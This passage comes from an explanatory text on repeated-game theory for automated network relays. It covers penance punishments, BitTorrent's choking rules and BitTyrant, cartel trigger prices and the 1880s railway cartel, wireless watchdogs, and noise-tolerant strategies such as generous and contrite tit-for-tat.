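The penance must be long enough to deter A from dropping, but short enough for A to accept it. If the penance lasts m rounds, A gains 2 by dropping and loses 3 in each of the next m rounds, so deterrence requires 3(δ + … + δ^m) ≥ 2. If A refuses to forward during the penance, it earns 1 instead of 0 in that round but postpones its return to normal by a round. A therefore complies at the start of the penance if 3δ^m ≥ 1.

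| Rounds of penance (m) | δ needed to deter a drop | δ needed for A to accept the penance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.667 | 0.333 |
| 2 | 0.457 | 0.577 |
| 3 | 0.418 | 0.693 |
| 4 | 0.407 | 0.760 |

Both conditions must hold, so two rounds of penance give the relays the lowest threshold, 0.577. Unlike mutual dropping, penance stops working if it is too long. At δ = 0.8, A would accept up to four rounds but would rather keep dropping than accept five. The relays can reduce the threshold further by ending the penance at random. If a shared random draw gives them an even chance of returning to normal after each round, the scheme works even at δ = 0.5, without requiring more patience than grim trigger.

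*Renegotiation-Proof Equilibria in Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma* showed that, with patient players, punishments that reward the punisher can sustain any outcome that gives each player more than it could secure alone. This refuted Joseph Farrell's 1983 conjecture that only permanent mutual defection would survive renegotiation in that game. Farrell and Maskin's general proof was later found to contain a faulty step. *A Note on "Renegotiation in Repeated Games"* (Günther, Kuzmics and Salomon, 2019) gave a counterexample and repaired the proof with slightly stricter conditions. The error doesn't affect the relay scheme, because we can check its conditions directly.

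The approach also suits the duopoly. Suppose a firm that deviates must produce nothing for one round while its rival produces 2/3. The rival earns 2/9 instead of its usual 1/8, so the offender cannot persuade it to skip the punishment. A firm that departs from these outputs gains 1/36 but must then sit out the next round, which costs it 1/8. Both firms therefore comply if δ/8 ≥ 1/36. The threshold is 2/9, or about 0.22, which is lower than the 9/32 needed for the severe round in which both firms suffer. Abreu knew that treating firms differently could help, but he found the best punishments of this kind much harder to describe, writing that they "have a rather complicated structure" (quoted in *A Note on Abreu (1986)*, 2010).

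It is not always possible to punish the offender without also hurting the punisher. Farrell and Maskin considered a form of stone-paper-scissors in which the winner gets 1 and both players get nothing if they tie. Any play that keeps one player's payoff low keeps the other's at least as low, so no cooperation survives renegotiation. In their model of firms that compete on price, full collusion survives only if each firm receives more than about 32 per cent of the profit, while in their quantity-setting model each firm needs only a ninth. An even split meets both conditions, but a dominant firm's threats may stop working if it wants most of the profit.

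Economists still disagree about what renegotiation would rule out. *Explicit Renegotiation in Repeated Games* calls the problem a longstanding challenge and lists several competing definitions. But for two firms designing relays, if their owners can talk after a drop, a penance that benefits the victim is safer than a punishment both would like to cancel. The penance gives B a reason to accuse A falsely, so it needs a log that B can't manipulate. A fine paid to B would have a similar effect without making B drop packets.

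### How BitTorrent withholds bandwidth

BitTorrent is a system in which people downloading the same file send pieces of it to one another. It uses short, reversible punishments among programs that deal mostly with strangers. Each downloader, or peer, wants to receive data quickly but has no direct need to send any. *Incentives Build Robustness in BitTorrent* (Cohen, 2003) describes the rules Cohen designed to make peers contribute.

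A peer uploads to only a few others at a time, four by default. Every ten seconds it checks how fast each of the others has been sending it data, averaged over about the last 20 seconds, and gives its upload slots to the fastest. It "chokes" the rest, temporarily refusing to upload to them. The connection stays open, and a choked peer can win back a slot at the next review by sending data faster. *BEP 3*, the protocol's official specification, defines choking as a notification, so the other peer doesn't have to infer from missing data that it has lost its slot.

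Earlier versions judged peers by how much data they had exchanged over the long term. Cohen found that this worked poorly because the value of a connection changes quickly as peers come and go. He set reviews ten seconds apart because a new transfer needs about that long to reach full speed, and more frequent changes would waste capacity. The length of the punishment therefore depended on network engineering as well as deterrence.

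If peers rewarded only those who had already sent them something, a newcomer with no pieces to offer could never start, and existing peers would never discover better partners. Each peer therefore gives one slot to another peer regardless of what it has sent, and changes the recipient every 30 seconds. That leaves enough time for the recipient to respond and for both transfers to reach full speed. Cohen called this an optimistic unchoke and compared it to cooperating on the first move in the prisoner's dilemma.

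Optimistic unchoking also helps peers recover. If a peer receives no piece from a partner for over a minute, it stops uploading to that partner except as an optimistic unchoke. It may then run several optimistic unchokes at once, which helps it find new partners sooner.

*BitTorrent is an Auction* (Levin, LaCurts and colleagues, 2008) describes BitThief, a program that tried to download without uploading, by collecting free slots from as many peers as possible. The paper also reports that removing the free slot punishes such free-riders more heavily but slows the average download.

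The rule for the other slots had a different weakness. A peer divides its upload capacity equally among the peers that hold its slots, so sending it more than the minimum needed to win a slot brings no extra data in return. *Do Incentives Build Robustness in BitTorrent?* (Piatek, Isdal and colleagues, 2007) estimated from measurements of real peers that a peer sending 100 kilobytes per second to each partner could cut that to 15 and lower its chance of getting data back by only about 1 per cent. Cutting from 15 to 10 would lower it by roughly 40 per cent.

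They then built BitTyrant, a client that estimates the minimum it must send each partner to keep its slot and how much it gets in return. It sends a partner 10 per cent less if the partner has reciprocated for three rounds, and 20 per cent more if the partner stops reciprocating. It ranks partners by the data they return for each unit it sends and works down the list until it has used up its upload capacity.

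Piatek and colleagues had BitTyrant and Azureus, an ordinary client, join 114 real groups of downloaders at the same time, with the same upload limit. In the median case BitTyrant was 1.72 times as fast, and a quarter of its downloads finished in half the time or less. It adjusted how much it sent to find the least that would keep its slots, without breaking the protocol or escaping punishment.

If everyone does this, the effect depends on how they use the capacity they save. In a test with 350 computers, downloads became faster when all of them ran BitTyrant but still contributed their spare capacity. When fast peers withheld the capacity that brought them no benefit, average download times for slow peers rose from 314 to 733 seconds. Times rose from 108 to 190 seconds even for peers that could upload 100 kilobytes per second, the researchers' cap for fast peers. Piatek and colleagues concluded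 that BitTorrent worked well mainly because most people didn't change their software, and fast peers contributed more than they needed to avoid punishment.

Cohen had described the rule as a variant of tit-for-tat, but Levin and colleagues argued that it is an auction. Peers bid with the bandwidth they send, and the highest bidders each win an equal share. A peer facing tit-for-tat does best by continuing to cooperate, but in this auction it does best by bidding just enough to win. Similarly, if relay A could forward part of B's traffic and B punished it only for forwarding less than 90 per cent, A would forward 90 per cent.

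Levin and colleagues proposed that each peer instead divide its bandwidth in proportion to what the others had sent it. A peer that sent slightly less would then always receive slightly less. They proved that, within their model, no peer could benefit from gaming this rule. In their experiments, clients using it downloaded faster against both ordinary BitTorrent clients and BitTyrant.

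## Deciding what evidence should trigger a punishment

The punishments described so far relied on an error-free log. If an acknowledgement goes missing, though, the log can show that A dropped a packet it actually forwarded. Both firms read the same entry, so both relays start a punishment that neither deserves. The harm depends on how often the log is wrong and how much punishment a single entry triggers.

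### What a 1 per cent error rate costs

Suppose the log records each relay's forwarded packets as dropped 1 per cent of the time and records every real drop, and let δ be 0.99. A packet wrongly recorded as dropped still reaches its destination, so both relays earn 3 in that round and lose only from the punishment that follows.

While both relays forward, the log shows no drop by either with probability 0.99 × 0.99 = 0.9801. The chance of an alarm, meaning an entry that shows a drop by at least one relay, is therefore 0.0199 per round. Under grim trigger the first alarm ends cooperation, so cooperation lasts an average of 1 / 0.0199, or about 50 rounds, which is less than a minute at one round per second.

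Let V be the value of a relay's payoffs, present and future, while cooperation lasts. Mutual dropping forever is worth 1 / (1 − 0.99) = 100, so

V = 3 + 0.99 × (0.9801 × V + 0.0199 × 100).

Solving this gives V = 4.9701 / 0.029701, or about 167.3. Multiplying by 1 − δ turns the total into an average of 1.67 per round, which is closer to the 1 that relays earn by always dropping than to the 3 they would earn if cooperation lasted.

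Now let both relays drop for two rounds after an alarm, ignore the log in the meantime, and then return to forwarding. The equation becomes

V = 3 + 0.99 × [0.9801 × V + 0.0199 × (1 + 0.99 + 0.99² × V)],

which gives V = 292.5, or 2.92 per round.

This milder punishment still deters dropping. An alarm replaces V in the next round with two rounds of mutual dropping followed by V, so each relay loses 3.79 points at today's value. By dropping a packet, A gains 2 points but raises the chance of an alarm from 0.0199 to 1, which loses it 0.9801 × 3.79 = 3.72 points on average. The same calculation for other punishment lengths gives the following results.

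| Rounds of punishment | Average payoff per round | A's net result from one drop |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.96 | +0.10 |
| 2 | 2.92 | −1.72 |
| 5 | 2.82 | −6.67 |
| 10 | 2.68 | −13.6 |
| 50 | 2.12 | −41.1 |
| Unlimited | 1.67 | −63.3 |

Under grim trigger, A risks losing more than thirty times what it could gain, and the excess punishment harms two honest relays. With a perfect log, a firm could add an extra round of punishment as insurance without lowering the average, but here each extra round lowers it by about 0.04 at first.

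Shortening the punishment helps more than improving the log. If the log misrecorded only one forwarded packet in 1,000, grim trigger would yield 2.67 per round, still less than a two-round punishment yields with the original log. Grim trigger does worse when the relays are more patient. At δ = 0.999, with the original 1 per cent error rate, it yields only 1.10, because the relays put more weight on the long stretch after cooperation has ended. Cooperation also ends sooner when there are more relays. If twenty relays shared the log and any alarm ended cooperation for all of them, it would last between five and six rounds on average.

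### Punishing when nobody has cheated

Economists encountered this problem in cartels whose members could not see one another's sales. *Noncooperative Collusion under Imperfect Price Information* (Green and Porter, 1984) models firms that each choose how much to produce and then see only the market price. Random shifts in demand also move the price, so a low price can mean that a rival overproduced or that customers bought less. The firms agree on a trigger price and restrict their output until the market price falls below it. They then compete normally for a fixed number of periods before restricting output again.

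A firm that produces slightly more than its share earns more today but makes the price more likely to fall below the trigger. In equilibrium, the extra profit from the last unit exactly balances the extra risk of a price war, so each firm keeps to its share. Because the firms know one another's costs, each can work out that the others have done the same. When the price falls below the trigger, they start a price war even though they all know that weak demand is to blame.

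Honest relays have to serve punishments for drops that never happened, because otherwise they would have no reason to stay honest. In the relay example, cancelling a two-round punishment at its start would save each relay 3.83 points, and both owners would know that the alarm was false. But if they cancelled every punishment for this reason, A could drop a packet whenever it liked and claim the log was wrong. As with grim trigger, the threat of punishment is credible, because no firm gains by restricting its output alone while the others compete.

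Deterrence depends on how much an agent's own choice changes its chance of punishment. Suppose that faulty code makes A drop one packet in 1,000. The log would still show about ten false drops for every true one, so only about one entry in eleven would be correct. Punishment based on these entries would deter dropping all the same, because a drop is certain to produce an entry and forwarding rarely does. If the designer punished only when an alarm probably reflected a real drop, these entries would never trigger the sanction.

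The firms in Green and Porter's model can have fewer price wars by lowering the trigger price, but cheating is then less likely to start one, so each war must last longer to deter it. The firms can also reduce the temptation to cheat by restricting output less. Porter (1981), in *Optimal Cartel Trigger Price Strategies*, showed that firms that choose the trigger price and the length of the war optimally will generally produce more than a monopolist would. They give up some profit between price wars because the agreement then needs less punishment to protect it. As the number of firms grows, their best total output approaches the competitive level, and greater randomness in demand never allows them to restrict output further.

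In the model, regular price wars help hold the cartel together. Green and Porter drew from this the lesson that a sudden price war need not mean a cartel is falling apart and the authorities have no need to step in, as observers had often assumed.

### How good the evidence has to be

How much cooperation can a given quality of evidence support? Let a be the probability of an alarm when both relays forward and b the probability when one of them drops. Let L be what an alarm costs each relay in future payoffs, at today's value. If V is again the value of cooperating, then V = R + δV − aL, and the average payoff per round, v = (1 − δ)V, is

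v = R − aL.

Dropping a packet gains T − R and raises the chance of an alarm by b − a, so deterrence requires (b − a)L ≥ T − R. The mildest punishment that deters therefore has L = (T − R) / (b − a). Substituting this into the first equation, and writing ℓ for the ratio b/a, gives the highest average the relays can reach:

v = R − (T − R) / (ℓ − 1).

The ratio ℓ is how many times likelier an alarm is after a drop than after cooperation.

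| ℓ | Highest average payoff per round |
|---|---|
| 2 | 1.00 |
| 3 | 2.00 |
| 5 | 2.50 |
| 10 | 2.78 |
| 50 | 2.96 |

If a drop only doubles the chance of an alarm, the punishments needed to deter it use up the whole benefit of cooperating, and the relays might as well drop from the start. When ℓ is 10, they keep most of the benefit. In the example above, ℓ is 1 / 0.0199, or about 50. The two-round punishment yields less than the 2.96 in the table because it is harsher than necessary, while one round is slightly too mild. The firms could reach 2.96 by punishing for one round and using a shared random draw to add a second round after about one alarm in twenty.

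The formula does not include the discount factor, δ, so when evidence is imperfect and relays use this kind of punishment, their average cannot exceed the figure in the table, however patient they are. Any pair with a δ of at least 0.5 can earn 3 per round if the evidence is perfect.

The derivation assumes that both relays see the same alarm, so they always agree on when a punishment begins. It also assumes that they are patient enough for L to be possible, since no punishment can lower a relay's payoff more than permanent mutual dropping does. Finally, it assumes that every alarm lowers both relays' payoffs by the same amount.

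How much patience the firms need depends on a and b separately. If the log catches every drop and raises a false alarm in 10 per cent of rounds, ℓ is 10 and the scheme works for any δ above about 0.56. If the log catches only 20 per cent of drops and raises a false alarm in 2 per cent of rounds, ℓ is still 10 and the best average still 2.78, but punishments are rarer and must be harsher, so δ must be at least 0.86. Patient firms can therefore reserve punishment for the strongest evidence, such as a whole batch of packets vanishing while the link was otherwise quiet, although more individual drops then go unpunished.

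A designer should try hardest to avoid the assumption that both relays are punished equally. When both relays drop, they lose 4 points between them in every round. If the log can be used to identify a suspect, the designer can choose a punishment that wastes fewer points. Suppose the suspected relay must transfer 2.04 points to the other in the next round. At δ = 0.99 this is just enough to deter a drop. An honest relay loses about 0.02 points per round to false accusations and receives about the same when the other is falsely accused, so the average stays at 3. Penance, in which the accused relay forwards while the other drops, wastes 1 point per round between them, and a single round of it after each accusation would leave the average at about 2.99.

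In many models, a cartel can avoid wasteful price wars by moving market share from firms that appear to have cheated to the others. Lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare credit the general form of this idea to the 1994 folk theorem for noisy public evidence. The firms in Green and Porter's model cannot use this method because they all sell the same product at the same price, so a low price does not indicate which firm may have cheated.

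### Pooling evidence over several rounds

If the evidence from one round is too weak, the firms can judge several rounds together. For example, a poor log might raise an alarm in 40 per cent of rounds when both relays forward and in 80 per cent when one drops. Here ℓ is 2, so punishing after single alarms achieves nothing. The firms could instead keep the log sealed for n rounds, then open it and punish only if every round shows an alarm.

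A single drop still only doubles the chance of punishment, because it changes one of the n entries. To deter it, the punishment must again be so harsh that honest relays expect to lose 2 points to false alarms. But they now lose those 2 points once per block of n rounds instead of once per round. For very patient relays, the highest average payoff from this scheme is

v = R − (T − R) / [n(ℓ − 1)].

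Each extra drop in a block doubles a relay's chance of punishment and earns it at most 2 more points, so a punishment that deters one drop also deters several.

| Rounds per review (n) | Average payoff for very patient relays | Lowest δ at which the scheme works |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | none below 1 |
| 2 | 2.0 | 0.93 |
| 5 | 2.6 | 0.992 |
| 10 | 2.8 | 0.9999 |

The last column shows the drawback of waiting. Ten false alarms in a row are so rare that the punishment must be enormous to deter anyone, and only extremely patient relays have enough future payoff to lose.

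Sealing the log matters as much as waiting. If the relays could read the entries as they arrived, they would know after one clean round that no punishment could follow in that block, and both would drop for the rest of it.

*Information and Timing in Repeated Partnerships* (Abreu, Milgrom and Pearce, 1991) separates three changes that people tend to lump together: making players more patient, shortening the period for which they are committed to an action, and shortening the delay before they receive accumulated information. With perfect monitoring, all three have the same effect. With imperfect monitoring, more patience always makes more cooperation possible, but the other two changes make less possible when players are already patient.

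This limits the advantage that machines get from speed. A relay that decides every second instead of every minute has a higher δ, but each round supplies only a sixtieth of the evidence. If the firms respond to each round separately, they base each punishment on weaker evidence. They may do better to let the relays act quickly but have the log report less often.

Requiring an alarm in every round simplifies the algebra, but engineers would more naturally count alarms. Suppose the firms open the log with the 1 per cent error rate every 100 rounds and punish if it shows five or more drops by either relay. An honest relay reaches five by bad luck in about 0.34 per cent of blocks. Dropping one packet raises a relay's chance of reaching five to about 1.8 per cent, and dropping every packet makes it certain. At δ = 0.999, 113 rounds of mutual dropping after a bad report deter any pattern of drops,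 and honest relays average a payoff of 2.99. The best they could average by reacting to each entry was 2.96, so counting removes about two-thirds of the remaining loss.

At δ = 0.99, the same review fails to deter cheating, however long the punishment lasts. A relay could gain about 127 points in present value by dropping packets throughout the block, while a punishment that starts 100 rounds from now could remove at most about 73. The firms would have to review the log more often and accept weaker evidence. They would also have to accept that if a relay breaks down early in a block, it will keep losing traffic until the block ends.

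### The railway cartel

The best-known test of Green and Porter's theory is the Joint Executive Committee, a cartel of American railways in the 1880s. It controlled eastbound freight, mostly grain, from Chicago to the Atlantic coast. Federal law did not yet forbid cartels, so it could openly set official rates and allot each company a share of the traffic. The cartel began with three members. According to Ellison's lecture slides, *Dynamic Competition*, it hired Albert Fink, the leading cartel consultant of the day, who collected detailed data on what each railway shipped out of Chicago.

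Robert Porter studied the cartel's weekly rates and shipments from January 1880 to April 1886. Rates also changed with demand and costs. When the Great Lakes were free of ice, for instance, ships competed for the grain. Porter therefore estimated demand and costs together with a markup that could switch between a high and a low level, and inferred from the data which weeks had the high markup and which had the low one. He rejected the hypothesis that shifts in demand and cost alone explained the rates.

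His estimates resembled an example in Green and Porter's paper. The chance of a trigger in any normal week is 2.5 per cent, so cooperation lasts 40 weeks on average. Each price war lasts ten weeks, so customers would see about one a year.

The sources disagree on exactly when the wars took place. Mariuzzo and Walsh (2013), in *Commodity Market Dynamics and the Joint Executive Committee, 1880–1886*, compared several measures over the 328 weeks. The cartel appeared stable in 203 of them based on reports in the trade and daily press, 246 based on Porter's estimates, and 251 based on rates recorded in an 1893 Senate report.

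Low markups in some weeks do not show what set off the price wars. Ellison (1994), in *Theories of Cartel Stability and the Joint Executive Committee*, compared Green and Porter's theory with a rival one by Julio Rotemberg and Garth Saloner, in which cartels are hardest to sustain when demand is temporarily high, because undercutting is then most profitable. His estimates gave some support to Green and Porter. As Mariuzzo and Walsh recount, he also used the railways' market shares to construct four measures of suspicious behaviour, such as one company carrying an unusually large amount of traffic. He found little evidence that such behaviour triggered price wars, but found that unexpected changes in demand did. Mariuzzo and Walsh used grain prices to measure these changes more directly and also found that wars followed unexpected movements in the New York market.

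This fits the model's prediction that bad luck triggers punishment. It does not prove that the railways never cheated, and Ellison himself examined whether they had secretly cut prices. Green and Porter assumed that firms could not single out a suspect, and they noted that completely accurate and current figures on market shares would not fit their model. The railways had Fink's figures for each company, so it is puzzling that the estimates suggest their wars followed shocks common to all of them. Perhaps the data arrived too late or contained too many errors to support an accusation.

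A cartel that knew why demand had fallen could have corrected for it before deciding whether to punish. Such information helps software agents only if they all have it. In *Algorithmic Collusion under Observed Demand Shocks*, Ye (2025) simulated two pricing programs that learned by trial and error and could see each other's past prices perfectly. At medium discount factors, programs that both observed demand learned to charge less in booms, when undercutting was most tempting, and more in downturns. When only one observed demand, the other responded to its low boom-time prices as if they were attempts to undercut, and the resulting price wars left prices low whatever the state of demand.

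Every price in that simulation was recorded correctly, but the uninformed program had no information about the circumstances that explained the prices. For the relays, the equivalent would be a log that lists dropped packets but not the congestion that made some drops unavoidable. A relay that lowers its traffic for a good reason needs a way to enter that reason in the shared record, and the other relays need a way to check it.

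### Wireless watchdogs

Relays that communicate by radio can gather some evidence without a central log. In 2000, Sergio Marti and colleagues proposed giving each device in a wireless network a "watchdog". When A hands B a packet to pass on to C, A keeps a copy and listens. A deletes the copy if it hears B transmit the packet within a set time. If not, A adds one to a tally of B's failures, and it reports B once the tally passes a limit.

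Radio collisions cause both false accusations and missed failures. If another device transmits near A just as B forwards the packet, A cannot make out B's signal and wrongly counts a failure. If the collision happens near C, A hears B forward the packet and deletes its own copy, but C never receives the packet. B can also cheat by transmitting loudly enough for A to hear but too quietly for C.

The tally pools evidence from many packets. Suppose collisions hide 10 per cent of the packets that B forwards. A single silence is then only ten times as likely after a drop as after forwarding. Over a block of 50 packets, an honest B would appear to drop 5 on average, and 15 or more in fewer than one block in 10,000. A relay that really dropped half its packets would appear to drop 27.5 on average and would almost always reach 15.

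This calculation, like the earlier ones about pooling, treats errors as independent. Collisions often come in bursts, because a neighbour sending a large file interferes with many packets in a row. Fifteen silences may then have a single innocent cause, and waiting for more adds little information. A can reduce the problem by ignoring silences that occur while it detects other traffic on the channel. Before choosing a limit, it should also measure the error rate on a relay its owner controls, under the heaviest traffic it expects.

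Only A can see its tally, so this is private monitoring. The formulas above assume a shared log, so they apply to watchdogs only if the relays publish their tallies and have a reason to report them truthfully.

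## Stopping a mistaken punishment from escalating

Better evidence makes mistaken punishments rarer but cannot eliminate them. The damage depends on how the punished relay responds. If it treats the punishment as a new offence and retaliates, one lost packet can lead to a series of reprisals that neither firm wanted.

### One accident between two tit-for-tat relays

Suppose both relays play tit-for-tat and have forwarded every packet so far. In round 2, a fault makes A drop a packet it meant to forward. This is an execution error. Unlike a false log entry, it loses the packet, and both relays see the drop. In round 3, B copies A's drop, while A copies B's forwarding. In round 4, A drops and B forwards. The table shows what happens under tit-for-tat and three possible repairs. F means forward, D means drop, and A's action comes first.

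| Round | Tit-for-tat | Generous tit-for-tat (one possible run) | Contrite tit-for-tat | Win-stay, lose-shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | F, F | F, F | F, F | F, F |
| 2 (A's accident) | D, F | D, F | D, F | D, F |
| 3 | F, D | F, D | F, D | D, D |
| 4 | D, F | F, F | F, F | F, F |
| 5 | F, D | F, F | F, F | F, F |
| 6 | D, F | F, F | F, F | F, F |

Under tit-for-tat, the relays keep alternating between forwarding and dropping until another error interrupts the pattern, and each averages a payoff of 2.5 per round. That error may restore mutual forwarding or leave both relays dropping.

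In the long run, relays A and B average only 2.25. B's action in round 3 copies A's in round 2, A's in round 4 copies B's in round 3, and so on, forming a chain of copied actions. Each error turns a forward into a drop or a drop into a forward, so after enough errors the chain is as likely to carry one as the other. A second chain, which starts with B's action in round 2, behaves the same way and is independent of the first. All four combinations of actions are then equally likely, and each relay averages (3 + 0 + 5 + 1) / 4 = 2.25.

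This is true of any error rate above zero and below one. Rarer errors only delay the decline. If each relay makes the wrong move 1 per cent of the time, its expected payoff falls to 2.58 by round 50. If it does so 0.1 per cent of the time, the payoff falls to about the same level by round 500.

### Repairing tit-for-tat

Generous tit-for-tat sometimes ignores a drop. After each one it forwards anyway with probability g. More forgiveness ends feuds sooner, but too much makes dropping profitable. For very patient agents, the most they can safely forgive is

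g = the smaller of 1 − (T − R) / (R − S) and (R − P) / (T − P).

The first expression is the highest g at which a partner cannot profit from a single drop. A gains 2 by dropping and loses 3 in the next round if B retaliates, so B must retaliate at least two-thirds of the time, which limits g to 1/3. The second is the highest g at which a partner cannot profit by dropping forever. A constant dropper averages 1 + 4g per round against B, which must not exceed 3, so g can be at most 1/2. The relays must meet both limits, so g is 1/3. Less patient relays must forgive less, and at a discount factor δ of 0.8 the limit on g falls to 1/6.

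With g at 1/3, A's accident leads to two further drops on average before one relay forgives the other. This generosity lowers B's payoff against a partner that always drops. B earns 0.67 per round, whereas strict tit-for-tat would eventually have earned it 1.

Contrite tit-for-tat ends the feud by having the relay at fault accept its punishment. Each relay starts in good standing. It loses that standing if it drops a packet without cause and regains it by forwarding. It drops only when it is in good standing and its partner is not. In the example, A loses its good standing in round 2, then forwards in round 3 while B drops. B keeps its good standing because it had cause to drop. Both forward from round 4.

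This is the same sequence as the one-round penance described earlier, so the threat is credible when δ is at least 2/3, unlike tit-for-tat's retaliation. A relay that drops on purpose gains nothing by blaming a fault, because the penalty is the same either way.

Win-stay, lose-shift repeats its last action after a payoff of 5 or 3 and switches after a payoff of 1 or 0. A relay using it therefore forwards if both relays made the same choice in the previous round and drops otherwise. After A's accident, both relays drop once and then both forward.

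It punishes a drop with only one round of mutual dropping, which is too mild at these payoffs. An agent that always drops also does well against it, because B returns to forwarding every second round. That agent earns 5, 1, 5, 1 and so on, while B averages 0.5. Like any two-round punishment, a version that drops for two rounds would deter a single drop if δ is at least 0.618.

Sometimes a relay makes the right move but its partner records it wrongly. Suppose A forwards in round 2, but B misses the acknowledgement and records a drop. The table compares how the strategies handle this misreading and how they handle execution errors, where each relay makes the wrong move 1 per cent of the time.

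| Strategy | Average payoff with execution errors | Recovers if only B misreads a packet? | Who can exploit it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tit-for-tat | 2.25 | No | Nobody, if δ is at least 2/3 |
| Generous (g = 1/3) | 2.97 | Yes, usually within a few rounds | Any partner less patient than g assumes |
| Contrite | 2.98 | No | Nobody, if δ is at least 2/3 and both relays agree on what happened |
| Win-stay, lose-shift | 2.95 | Yes, after one round of B dropping and one of both dropping | Constant droppers |

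Contrition fails after a misreading because neither relay treats itself as at fault. B treats its drop in round 3 as justified, but A treats it as unprovoked and retaliates in round 4, which B treats as a second offence. The two then take turns retaliating, exactly as they would under tit-for-tat.

Wu and Axelrod (1995) compared these three repairs in *How to Cope with Noise in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, using tournaments between programs, simulations in which successful strategies became more common, and theoretical analysis. Generous tit-for-tat did very well when the other players had not adapted to errors. When the other players had adapted, contrite tit-for-tat restored cooperation even more effectively.

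Whether a contrite relay can end a feud depends on its partner's strategy. If A is contrite and B plays ordinary tit-for-tat, A can end a feud that its own error started. But if B made the error, A retaliates, B retaliates in turn, and the feud goes on. A generous A would end it whichever relay made the error. Contrition therefore suits two relays from the same vendor, but generosity is safer with an unfamiliar relay.

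No strategy stays safe forever in a population whose members keep changing. *No strategy can win in the repeated prisoner's dilemma* (García and van Veelen, 2018) explains that agents that always cooperate can spread among tit-for-tat players because they do just as well there. Once they are common, constant defectors can move in and exploit them. The paper argues that every equilibrium of the repeated game is vulnerable in this way, because some harmless newcomer can always open the way for a harmful one. Errors help unconditional cooperators spread faster. Among tit-for-tat relays that sometimes fail, a relay that always forwards averages a payoff close to 3 instead of 2.25, so its owner has a good reason to delete the retaliation code.

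### What people do when moves go wrong

Fudenberg, Rand and Dreber (2012), in *Slow to Anger and Fast to Forgive*, studied 384 people at Harvard who played repeated prisoner's dilemmas. Each round had a 7/8 chance of being followed by another. In the main treatments, a computer changed each intended move to its opposite with probability 1/8. Players knew when the computer had changed their own move, but they saw only the move their partner played, not the one their partner intended, so they could not tell an accidental defection from a deliberate one.

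A player who cooperated gave up 2 points, and the partner gained 3, 4, 5 or 8 points, depending on the treatment. When the gain was 3 points, constant defection was the only equilibrium, and people cooperated in 32 per cent of rounds. With larger gains, cooperation could be an equilibrium, and people cooperated in 49 to 61 per cent of rounds.

The researchers also ran the treatment with the largest benefit at lower error rates. They measured how often people kept cooperating right after a partner's first defection, which they called leniency, and how often people who had started to punish returned to cooperation, which they called forgiveness.

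| Chance that a move is changed | Leniency | Forgiveness | Cooperation in all rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 42% | 19% | 78% |
| 1/16 | 77% | 47% | 82% |
| 1/8 | 66% | 32% | 59% |

Many players said they had excused a first defection because they assumed it was an error. Common strategies included tit-for-two-tats, which defects only after two defections in a row, and versions of grim trigger that waited for two or three consecutive bad rounds before punishing. The researchers found no sign that anyone used win-stay, lose-shift, even though they had chosen the payoffs in one treatment to make it an equilibrium.

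To see which strategies earned the most, they simulated each one against the mix that people seemed to be using. With the largest benefit and an error rate of 1/8, tit-for-two-tats earned 29.7 points per game, tit-for-tat 29.0, win-stay-lose-shift 25.4, grim trigger 24.0 and constant defection 21.0. Waiting for a second defection raised the score slightly, and being able to forgive raised it much more. FORRT's database of replications records one success, by Colin Camerer and colleagues in 2016.

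People might be less lenient if their partners were trying to exploit them. If B played tit-for-two-tats, relay A could drop every other packet without ever being punished, and would average 4 to B's 1.5. Fudenberg and colleagues confirmed that alternating defeats tit-for-two-tats in all their treatments with frequent errors, but hardly any of their players tried it. Software that searches for the most profitable response is more likely to find it, as BitTyrant did with BitTorrent's upload slots.

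Errors can also make a lenient threat more effective. Grim trigger with a single warning defects forever only after two consecutive rounds containing a defection. Without errors, a player can defect once and then cooperate again without being punished. Errors make this risky, because an accidental defection in the next round could trigger permanent punishment. Fudenberg and colleagues calculated that, for the largest benefit of cooperation they considered, this strategy is an equilibrium when the error rate is between about 3 and 28 per cent, but not when it is zero.

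### When each relay has its own evidence

Fudenberg's players agreed on what each of them had done, but relays under private monitoring may not. When they disagree, a justified punishment looks like an unprovoked attack to the relay being punished.

Fixed-length punishments may still repeat forever. Suppose each relay responds to a drop by dropping for three rounds, whatever happens in the meantime, and then returns to forwarding. If the relays shared a log, they would start and stop punishing together. Suppose instead that each relies on its own record, and in round 2 B wrongly records a drop by A.

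| Round | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | F | F | D | D | D | F | D | D | D |
| B | F | D | D | D | F | D | D | D | F |

B punishes in rounds 3 to 5. A first sees a drop in round 3, so it punishes in rounds 4 to 6. When B returns to forwarding in round 6, it sees A still dropping and starts punishing again. The relays keep triggering each other's punishments until another error breaks the pattern, even though every entry in both records after the first error is accurate. Each relay's payoff averages 1.75 per round.

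The relays can avoid this by announcing punishments. If B tells A which packet is missing and when the punishment will end, A knows that it is not under attack and can stop when B does. But B could drop packets for profit and call it punishment, so A needs some way to check the claim, such as a signed receipt from the packet's destination.

Other strategies work even when the players don't agree on what happened. Normally A would have to guess what B saw to predict what B will do next. If B uses a belief-free strategy, A doesn't need to guess, because A's choices are as good as each other whatever B is about to do. At δ = 0.8, if misreadings are rare enough to ignore, B could use the following probabilities.

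| B's last action | What B saw A do | Probability that B forwards next |
|---|---|---|
| Forward | Forward | 1 |
| Forward | Drop | 1/2 |
| Drop | Forward | 1/2 |
| Drop | Drop | 1/4 |

A's payoffs from now on are worth 15 if B is about to forward and 10 if B is about to drop, whether A forwards or drops. For example, suppose B is about to forward. If A forwards, it gets 3 + 0.8 × 15 = 15. If it drops, it gets 5 now and then faces an even chance of 15 or 10, which comes to 5 + 0.8 × 12.5 = 15. If both relays use this strategy, neither can gain by doing anything else, so it is an equilibrium.

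When misreadings are more common, B has to adjust the probabilities, and the relays average slightly less than 3. A more serious weakness is that A has no positive reason to forward. If dropping saved A slightly more than B had assumed, A would drop every time. A designer who is unsure of the partner's payoffs would do better with generous tit-for-tat and a g somewhat below its limit, which gives the partner a definite reason to cooperate.

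### Agents that disagree about what is fair

Two relays can also feud when each sees exactly what the other did. Under the folk theorem, patient relays can sustain many arrangements, including one in which A drops every fifth packet and averages 3.4 while B averages 2.4. Suppose A's owner paid for the radio mast and considers that arrangement fair, while B's owner expects both relays to forward everything. When A drops a packet in round 5, both relays follow their own rules correctly: B punishes the drop, and A punishes B for punishing it without justification.

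Forgiveness does little here. It can stop the response to one drop, but A will drop again in round 10.

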